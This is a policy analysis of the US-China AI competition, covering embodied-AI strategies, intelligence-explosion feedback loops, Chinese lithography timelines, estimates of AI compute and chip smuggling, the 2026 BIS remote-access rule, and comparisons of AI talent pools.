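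### Learning from the physical world

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, a 2026 article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab describes the route many Chinese scientists expect AI to take to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu (now Z.ai), outlines it as building a brain, giving it hands and feet, and training it on the results of what it does.

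The first step is a model that handles images, video and sound as well as text, and that can predict how its actions will change its surroundings. Researchers call the predicting part a world model. Yan Junjie, who runs the AI company MiniMax, says AGI is inherently multimodal, meaning it needs all these kinds of input. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has named multimodality as one of his company's three bets. The other two are natural language, and mathematics with coding. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-affiliated laboratory, predicted that world models would become the main route to AGI in 2026, and ByteDance is pursuing them.

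The second step is "embodied AI", which puts the model into a robot or another machine. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, thinks AI needs embodiment to understand the physical world. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University expects models to interact first with people, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical world. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, also puts embodiment last.

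In the third step, the robots' experience goes back into training, the improved model goes back into the robots, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has completed this cycle yet. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, argues that existing data can't sustain it because they contain only what people have already expressed.

Few Chinese organisations are committed to all three steps. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, Z.ai treats coding agents as central, and Yao expects large models to remain the foundation. In *China’s Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) see a broad consensus among leading Chinese scientists that embodiment matters, though they base this on selected favourable statements. They also warn that embodiment won't automatically lead to AGI and may just produce more useful robots.

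Qian suggests that the theory suits a country short of chips. If AI reaches AGI mainly by automating coding, China's chip shortage is a central problem. If AGI needs robots, China's factories become an advantage, and the process takes long enough for Chinese chips to improve. She thinks necessity, government policy and sincere belief all probably played a part. Convenience can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang Bo was working on embodied AI in the 1980s. Qian suggests that the American expectation that software will be decisive likewise suits a country with plenty of chips and less manufacturing.

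The Chinese government's interest in robots may have little to do with AGI. MERICS (2026), a German institute that studies China, lists economic growth and military power among the benefits Beijing sees in embodied AI, but mentions AGI only as a possible one.

The embodied theory also concerns what a machine needs to match human intelligence in general, while the chip argument requires only AI that can do AI research, which Claude already does in part without a body. Chinese scientists could be right that AGI needs a body and still lose a contest decided by software.

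### Two loops

Ngor Luong wrote *Two Loops* (2026) as a staff paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its argument doesn't depend on robots leading to AGI. In the first loop, which is digital, Chinese companies release models openly, developers adapt them, and other developers build on the adaptations. By the end of 2025, developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

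Her second loop is physical. When factories, warehouses and robot makers use AI models, they generate data that can be used to improve the models, which makes them useful for more tasks. In one Guangdong factory, AI used data from high-definition cameras to improve quality inspection, which cut equipment repair rates by 20% and saved more than a million yuan a year.

Small models connect the two loops. A factory can train a small open model a little further on pictures from its own production line and run it on modest hardware. Export controls affect the digital loop by limiting the training of large models, but Luong considers them poorly suited to stopping the physical one.

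A lead in factory data might also last longer than a lead in algorithms. Training methods leak, but a competitor can't easily get years of recordings from another company's factory. Other Chinese companies can't easily get them either. Luong quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie, who complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered".

The weak point is the step from better factories to better AI in general. Pictures of faulty parts help a model find faulty parts, but Luong gives no evidence that they would help it design an experiment. The physical loop could therefore make Chinese industry more productive while American companies keep the best models. Higher productivity would still be a large advantage if national power came mainly from using AI widely, and Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes China as competing "on a different axis", deployment.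 But Luong cites a Microsoft estimate that 28.3% of Americans and only 16.3% of people in China were using AI in late 2025. Microsoft had weaker data for China, and the estimate is weak evidence about AI use in factories.

Robots also need chips. In Reuters interviews published in Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*, Zhu Mingxuan, who develops robot AI at the Chinese company JoyIn, says the shortage of advanced chips will become a serious problem as robots grow more capable. A co-founder of Spirit AI, another Chinese robotics company, calls the robot's brain "the weakest link". Chen (2026) writes in *China’s robot firms’ lament* that Chinese robotics companies lack good robot brains and sufficient data.

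Collecting the data is slow because a robot has to act in real time. China shipped 14,400 humanoid robots in 2025, roughly 80% of the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out AI "classrooms" to fuel humanoid robot boom* (2026). If each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would take about three and a half years to reach 100 million hours. The industry seems to hope that this much data will produce general embodied intelligence, but a growing number of practitioners doubt it, according to Gasgoo's *Embodied AI Faces More Than Just a Data Shortage* (2026). China is adding robots and has opened more than 70 training centres for them, so it could reach that total sooner. Simulations are faster still, but they don't reproduce physical contact perfectly.

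### When software is not enough

A slower contest could also follow if AI takes over software research first and then runs out of easy improvements. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops: AI improves AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chip factories, along with the mines and machines that supply them.

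| What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | About 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% |

A loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output, because each doubling then comes sooner than the last. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output per doubling of research effort, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Below one, progress slows again after the initial boost from automation. They call their probabilities very rough and leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

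They think an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone would most likely happen in the United States, which has most of the chips and leading companies. If rapid progress also requires a huge expansion of industry, they think China is more likely to play a large part, because it has a strong industrial base and fewer regulatory obstacles.

One of their scenarios combines the two. Software improves rapidly until each chip can do about a thousand times as much as before, then progress slows and further gains depend on better chips and more factories. The United States would probably lead the first stage. Whether it led the second would depend on how quickly it could build, and on whether China had obtained the improved software by then.

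### Before or after 2030

New chip factories take years, so a country that enters a rapid software explosion has to rely mostly on the chips it already has. If the American stock of chips doubles every *a* years and the Chinese stock every *b* years, then after *t* years the American lead is

lead = starting lead × 2^(t/a − t/b)

Suppose the United States starts with ten times as many chips as China, and that the American stock doubles every 18 months while the Chinese stock doubles every 12. If automated research takes off after two years, the United States still has 6.3 times as many chips. If it takes off after eight years, the lead is only 1.6 times, and by year ten there is no lead. These growth rates are invented, and if China's stock grew more slowly than America's, a later takeoff would mean a larger American lead.

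Even the AI Futures Project, which expects an American victory, accepts that China would benefit if AI research were automated later. It thinks the United States can find enough electricity by 2028, but says this conclusion is "only as strong as our timelines". Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese plan that assumes a long contest. China would accept weaker models while it works on catching up in chips, which it expects to take ten years.

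How soon China can catch up depends largely on lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. Chinese chipmakers use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print the finest layers in several passes. In Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, the lithography expert Chris Mack says that three DUV passes cost about as much as one EUV pass, but four cost more, and every extra pass adds errors.

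*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when China will produce its own machines on a commercial scale. Its starting points are the mid-2030s for immersion DUV, the better kind of DUV machine, and the late 2030s for EUV.

A report soon cast doubt on part of that forecast. ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (July 2026) relayed the report, which said that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, with the first deliveries due that year. The report relied on two anonymous sources, and a chipmaker can receive a machine long before using it to make chips in volume.

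EUV looks further off. A Huawei executive confirmed in October that China is developing EUV machines but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* says that Beijing wants to make chips with EUV by 2028, but that people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic and outside experts doubt China will have a viable machine within a decade. One Chinese start-up's prototype light source produces a little over 15 watts, while commercial machines need about 500.

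The United States could therefore still be well ahead if takeoff happens in 2031. The case for China becomes much stronger from the mid-2030s, or earlier if China can make up for weaker chips by using large numbers of them.

### An early lead that compounds

Those who expect fast software automation reply that the United States could be too far ahead by the time the slower loops matter. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies three ideas that became popular among American policymakers: AGI is close, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever gets there first will dominate for good. The reply depends on some version of all three.

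Suppose automation doubles the efficiency of American software every six months and that of Chinese software every year. After five years, American software would be 32 times as efficient as Chinese software, and China would need far more chips than the United States to compensate. But if Chinese laboratories obtained every American method six months late, American software would never be more than twice as efficient. The reply therefore depends heavily on preventing leaks.

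Better software could also speed up the slower loops. In the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe, AI improves so much within months that it shortens the delays in designing and making chips. Better software may also help with robots. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, says his company has tested OpenAI's GPT-6 on its robots with encouraging results, and that GPT-7 could bring a breakthrough. If he is right, progress in robotics may depend more on American software than on Chinese factory data, although Chinese companies would still make most of the robots.

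Like their American counterparts, MiniMax and other Chinese laboratories are automating their coding, according to Qian. She also notes that the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claims its system discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. She argues that Western analysts overlook such work because Chinese laboratories rarely describe it as self-improvement.

### What would tell them apart

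If software alone is enough, progress at the leading American companies should keep accelerating as agents take over more of the research, even after adjusting for growth in compute. METR's November study of Anthropic found one such acceleration. If progress stops accelerating while automation keeps rising, that would support the case that the outcome depends on the slower contest. The gap between American and Chinese models is harder to interpret, because a stable gap could mean either that automation achieves little or that Chinese laboratories quickly copy what it produces.

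Wang has proposed testing whether robots can complete 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar environments from spoken instructions. If a model trained mostly on text and video passes first, large collections of robot data were not necessary. If only models trained on such collections pass, China's investment looks better. But the embodied route to AGI needs more than capable robots, so a more informative test would be whether robot data also make a model better at something like mathematics or planning experiments.

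The chip dates are easier to check. If Chinese DUV machines are making advanced chips in volume by 2028, Low and colleagues' forecast was too pessimistic about China, and the American lead could be much smaller by the time of a takeoff, even one in the early 2030s. If no Chinese EUV machine has made a working chip by 2030, the United States will probably keep its lead until at least the mid-2030s.

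## How large the American compute lead is

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 14%. They differ mostly because some count the chips that Chinese companies own, some the chips located in China, and others all the chips that Chinese companies can use, wherever those are.

### Owning, hosting and using chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years. That is about one million H100-equivalents (H100e) out of 20 million. Google alone owned about five million.

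China's share is about twice as large when compute is counted by location. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an October 2026 analysis of customs records, which found that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Customs records may include some chips that never appear in Nvidia's official sales to China. In 2024–25 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

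The broadest count, Aqib Zakaria's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, also includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. Zakaria estimates China's compute at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| Estimate | China's compute | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner, end of 2025 | Just over 5% of the world total | Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought legally | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, smaller Chinese chipmakers |
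| Epoch AI, by location, since 2022 | About 10%, against 72% in the US | Chips that ended up in China, including home-made ones | Chips rented abroad |
| ChinaTalk, by access | 2.8 million H100e, about 14% | Legal imports, smuggled chips, home-made chips and chips rented abroad | Any deduction for chips that have worn out |

The highest and lowest figures differ because they count different chips. Without smuggled chips, rented chips and those from the smaller Chinese manufacturers, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 1.2 million H100e, or 6% of the world's compute.

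The size of the American lead also depends on how compute is counted. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies. Counted by location, the United States has about seven times as much as China. ChinaTalk's estimate implies a ratio of about six to one, with a range from roughly three to one up to ten to one, if the United States and its allies can use everything that China can't. The tenfold lead that many defenders of the chip argument assume is therefore reasonable for chips that China owns, but probably too high for chips that it can use. Access matters more than ownership for automated research, since an automated researcher works just as well on a rented chip.

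These figures compare peak arithmetic speeds, and Epoch and ChinaTalk both doubt that Huawei's chips perform as well in practice as on paper. Peak speed understates how well the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China, performs at inference.

The figures are also getting old. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. China's share of ownership was already falling at the end of 2025, and Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so the lead in chips owned has probably grown since then.

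### Where the 2.8 million come from

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

Zakaria is most confident about the legal imports, because the companies that sell them are public. More than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute comes from Huawei. Remote access is the largest source and the least certain. Zakaria calls it "the mother of all uncertainties", and his figure includes a multiplier for data centres that nobody has found yet.

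He also thinks Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel between countries. A reader objected that this delay shouldn't prevent training, which seems right. During training, the chips mostly exchange results inside the data centre, so it hardly matters where the engineers are. The reader thought Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were the bigger obstacle.

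In the second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino worked from demand instead. He estimated that China's chatbots, recommendation systems, surveillance cameras and training runs need at least 558,000 H100e. He then assumed that only 20% of China's chips are busy at any moment, which gives a total of 2.8 million H100e.

The agreement between the two estimates offers limited reassurance, because Corvino's depends heavily on the share of chips assumed to be busy. His method would give 5.6 million if 10% were busy and 1.9 million if 30% were. He describes a good deal of his own analysis as guesswork.

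Another reader cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations a second, about what one H100 can do in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the speech's figure is also for 16-bit arithmetic, China had about 1.6 million H100e at home, not far from the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk's figures imply excluding rented chips.

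### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using this median instead of ChinaTalk's 452,000 raises China's total to about three million H100e. If the true figure were at the top of the range, most of the AI compute inside China would be smuggled.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal market and reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each point. For the export side, it added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It adjusted this down for allegations that might be false or exaggerated and up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000. For the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each probably sold, and got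 about 700,000. The final estimate averages the two, giving the export side more weight.

The adjustment for undetected smuggling matters most. Epoch's median guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that a quarter of smuggling comes to light. If only 10% did, the low end of Epoch's range, the same cases would imply two and a half times as much smuggling. Epoch gives the high end as 80% in the text but 60% in a footnote.

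Two cases account for nearly 90% of the compute that Epoch's database lists as allegedly diverted to China. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though they explicitly claim in the indictment only that $510 million worth of servers reached China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations in the database are unproven, and some of the missing chips may never have gone to China.

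Earlier estimates are similar, but they are not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk started from that figure, and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method. Epoch and ChinaTalk are fairly close on the number of chips, at 466,000 and 378,000. They differ more on compute because Epoch thinks more of the chips were Blackwells. Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation on sale in 2025, has about 2.5 times the arithmetic speed of an H100. A single new case can also change these estimates a lot. The Supermicro indictment alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

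Enforcement depends on the exporting countries, since selling these chips isn't illegal inside China. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism because his department has not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Even if enforcement were perfect, removing all the smuggled chips from ChinaTalk's total would raise the American lead only from about six to one to about seven to one.

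### Renting chips abroad

Remote access means renting chips in a data centre abroad instead of importing them. A company in Shenzhen can send its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it. "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it," an investor says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

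Most companies understood the law that way until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity was a service and not an export. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but the rule did not expressly include renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips.

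IFP thinks remote access could account for a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Singh cites. ChinaTalk estimates that the share is already 36%, which is higher than IFP's figure for the end of 2027.

BIS filed an interim rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

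- A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Companies with a parent headquartered there count too.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed, at one data centre or several linked ones. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
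- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".
- Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence because BIS sees a risk that they will end up in China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

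The first requirement also applies to chips already abroad if a data centre later rents them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Suppliers have to ask data centres who their customers are and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what to show people on social media. That is a substantial exception for a company like ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

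If the rule ended all remote access, China's compute would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e on ChinaTalk's figures, and the American lead would grow from 6:1 to 10:1. That is a much bigger effect than stopping all smuggling would have. The actual effect will be smaller because of the exemption, the threshold and any licences BIS grants. The threshold should also restrict large training runs more than inference, which companies can spread over many small sites.

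The rule may not survive a court challenge. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of renting. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legal authority. BIS (2026) says the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as evidence of a split within the government.

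The rule was in force when Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) appeared on 1 December, but the first licensing deadline was more than two months away. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

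A week before the rule took effect, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue published evidence that several Chinese companies had used Blackwell chips, which they can't import without an American licence. The evidence appears in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*.

Before training, software fills a model's parameters with pseudo-random numbers generated from a starting number called a seed. Where each number goes depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training leaves some of these numbers almost unchanged, so anyone with the finished model can try to work out which seed and which kind of chip produced them. DePue searched about six trillion combinations. In a search that large, he would expect the best match by chance to be about eight standard deviations above random noise. His strongest matches for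 six Chinese models were between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations above it.

The six models come from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, the older Nvidia generation that includes the H100. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent also match Hopper. He tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their chips, and it was right for all of them.

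There is strong evidence that somebody set up these models on Blackwell chips. It is less clear that the companies also trained them on Blackwell, since they could have switched to other chips after that step. The method can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. A US official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek's chips were probably in Inner Mongolia (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand, where renting them was apparently legal at the time (Tom's Hardware, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

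Independent checks are also incomplete. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed his results, but he doesn't name them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, in mid-November the public code covered only some of the models, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

DePue estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. His best estimates for five runs add up to between 6,600 and 9,250 chips, although Barik, in *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips*, reports a total of about 12,000 from the same study. Even 12,000 Blackwell chips equal only about 30,000 H100e, around 1% of what ChinaTalk thinks China can use. The study is therefore weak evidence about the size of China's total stock, but it does suggest that some of the best Chinese laboratories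 can get enough of the newest chips for their most important training runs. All five runs would probably have exceeded the new rule's threshold, so the rule could make a difference if the chips were abroad.

### OpenAI against DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance

OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That is more than all Chinese companies legally owned. Google DeepMind used about 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory one million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million.

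Epoch's explorer doesn't cover Chinese developers, and information about them is fragmentary. DeepSeek disclosed that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, and DePue estimates that V4-Pro, released in April 2026, used the equivalent of about 5,000 or 6,000 H100s. DeepSeek must have more chips to serve customers and run experiments. The Wall Street Journal has reported that about 36,000 Blackwell chips are going into data centres in Malaysia for ByteDance. These chips provide about 90,000 H100e, a twentieth of OpenAI's total, but they are only part of what ByteDance uses. Alibaba's chip subsidiary had sold an estimated 470,000 chips, equivalent to 70,500 H100s, though it isn't clear how many Alibaba uses itself.

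Corvino estimates that all Chinese developers together need about 128,000 H100e for training and experiments. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, which would give its researchers some 870,000 H100e, nearly seven times as much. The comparison is rough because Corvino's figure is a minimum, extrapolated mostly from one disclosed DeepSeek run.

### What China could gain by concentrating its chips

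American compute is spread over many companies and uses. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five leading American developers together probably account for less than half of the world's operational AI compute, and OpenAI for only 10% to 15%. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, or serves other cloud customers. Pooling chips, as China does in the AI Futures Project's scenario, therefore narrows the gap between the leading projects:

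lead of the largest project = national lead × (share of American chips in the largest American project ÷ share of Chinese chips in the largest Chinese project)

If the United States has six times as many chips as China and each country puts a tenth of its chips into its largest project, the American project is also six times as large. If China instead pooled two-thirds of its 2.8 million H100e, as it does in that scenario, its project would have about 1.9 million, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

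China couldn't pool all of those chips. More than a third are in other countries, where Beijing can't requisition them and Washington may now be able to cut off access to them. If China pooled two-thirds of the remaining 1.8 million, it would have 1.2 million, which would leave OpenAI ahead by about 1.4 to one. Chinese companies would have to use the other third for everything else, from chatbots to online shopping. Many of the pooled chips would also be too different to work well together in a single training run, although they could still run automated researchers or separate experiments.

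A project devoted entirely to research could get by with less compute. To match the roughly 870,000 H100e that OpenAI used for research, China would need slightly under half of the chips on its territory. Committing that many would be a drastic step for a government, but it is numerically possible.

The main drawback of pooling is that China can gain from it only once. Once China has pooled two-thirds of its chips, it can't raise that share much further, while the largest American companies are still increasing their shares. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If OpenAI's share of American compute rose from 10% to 30% and the national lead stayed the same, OpenAI's lead over a pooled Chinese project would triple.

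## How deep China's talent pool is and what automation leaves for it

The American lead in chips ranges from three to one to fourteen to one, depending on which chips you count. China's lead in people also depends on whom you count. It is more than three to one among new science and engineering graduates, but only about 1.2 to one among authors at the leading AI conference. In 2022, most of the very best researchers still worked outside China.

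### From graduates to conference authors

Chinese universities awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with about 500,000 at American universities. Damien Ma, director of the think tank Carnegie China, gave these figures in a Washington Post article that 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026) summarises. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it produces slightly fewer of these graduates per head.

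ARI puts China ahead of the United States by a little under two to one in both doctorates and software engineers. Some of the American doctorates go to Chinese citizens. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports in *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* that roughly 83% of recent Chinese recipients of American science and engineering doctorates were still in the United States five years later, down from more than 90% in the early 2000s.

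| Group | Year | China | United States | China's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New bachelor's graduates in science and engineering | 2020 | 1.7 million | 500,000 | 3.4 to 1 |
| Software engineers | 2023 | 7 million | 4 million | 1.8 to 1 |
| New doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 2025 (projection) | 77,000 | 40,000 | 1.9 to 1 |
| Active AI researchers | Reported in 2026 | 51,000 | 14,000 | 3.6 to 1 |
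| Sampled authors at the NeurIPS conference, by place of work | 2025 | 4,174 | 3,514 | 1.2 to 1 |

China's lead doesn't shrink steadily from row to row. It is largest in the data firm Digital Science's count of active AI researchers, but that count includes students, who make up 47% of China's total and about 30% of the West's, according to The Economist. If the American share is also 30%, China's lead without students is about 2.8 to one.

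NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, accepts about a quarter of submitted papers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Ma and Binyi Yang traced the careers of authors at the 2025 conference. According to 세계일보's *"최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상"*, their sample covers the 10,280 of 25,677 authors whose undergraduate and graduate education they could establish. Earlier studies used the same approach for the 2019 and 2022 conferences.

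| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |

The 2019 figures come from a much smaller sample of 675 authors and group them by the nationality of their employer, but the change is too large to be an accident of sampling. The Economist independently examined almost 4,000 authors from 2025 and found a similar result, with 37% working for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones.

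It is less certain that these authors are the people who matter most. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need top conference papers to win promotion, while much of America's best talent works in secretive companies. Google had more authors in the sample than any other institution in 2022 but only the seventh most in 2025, which may only mean that it is publishing less.

Narrower measures disagree. *Behind the U.S.-China AI Race* (zhangxinyue, 2025) reports that only 12% of a smaller group of top researchers worked in China in 2022, compared with 27% of NeurIPS authors. The 12% figure is now old, and China's share of NeurIPS authors has grown by half since then. By contrast, a ranking by the Chinese company Dongbi places just 20 of the world's top 100 AI researchers in the United States (cited in zhangxinyue, 2025). Dongbi uses its own system to score published papers, so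 its ranking would also miss people whose employers keep their work secret.

### The people behind the leading models

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, identified 356 authors across the seven main papers that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, had published by April 2026. They could establish affiliations for 271, of whom 145 (53.5%) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. China can therefore staff a leading laboratory largely with people who have never worked or studied abroad.

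DeepSeek has also benefited from American training. The 80 authors who had ever had an American affiliation were the most cited group, and most of them are now in China. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers had purely Chinese careers. The Economist says that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree, but that may not contradict these figures, since someone can hold a research post abroad without taking a degree there. In an earlier version of the study, the Hoover Institution found that 49 DeepSeek researchers had held a research position in the United States, most for a year or less.

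American laboratories rely on Chinese researchers too. According to a leaked list, half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. The Economist found that 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. The share among researchers could be higher, because the 483 included marketing and design staff.

None of this shows which country has more people capable of building a leading model. A laboratory may need only a few hundred of them, and no public count covers the research staff of all the main companies. A larger pool of graduates should contain more exceptional people, but they add to China's total only if they work in China.

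### How migration shrinks the lead

In Carnegie's sample, 5,903 authors had a first degree from China and about 1,370 had one from the United States, a Chinese lead of 4.3 to one. The lead shrinks to 1.2 to one when authors are counted by where they work, because China had lost 1,847 of its graduates to other countries and gained 118 people from abroad, while the United States had lost 155 and gained 2,300.

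About 1,250 of the authors working in the United States, over a third of the total there, had studied in China. If they all moved to China, it would have 2.4 authors for every one in the United States, double the current ratio. Noahpinion reasonably lists driving out Chinese talent among the ways Washington could squander its lead in AI.

Most Chinese researchers already in the United States have stayed so far. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, looked up 100 researchers from the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and were then at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still there, ten had gone to Chinese institutions and three had gone elsewhere. The ten include two founders, one of them Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, and five professors at leading universities, so the ten per cent figure may understate what China gained.

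The larger change is that fewer researchers are coming to the United States. In 2022, 32% of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked there. By 2025 only 21% did, while the share working in China had risen from 57% to 69%. Fortune (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports a much steeper decline in the number of AI scholars moving to the United States, which had fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the past year, though more were still entering than leaving.

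The United States hasn't become less dependent on Chinese researchers as a result. Ma says the Chinese share of AI researchers working in the United States rose by four percentage points between the two most recent surveys, according to InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* puts the share at 38% in 2022, higher than Ma's starting figure, which would mean it has hardly changed. Either way, the United States attracts a smaller part of a much larger Chinese pool.

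### Visas, job offers and exit bans

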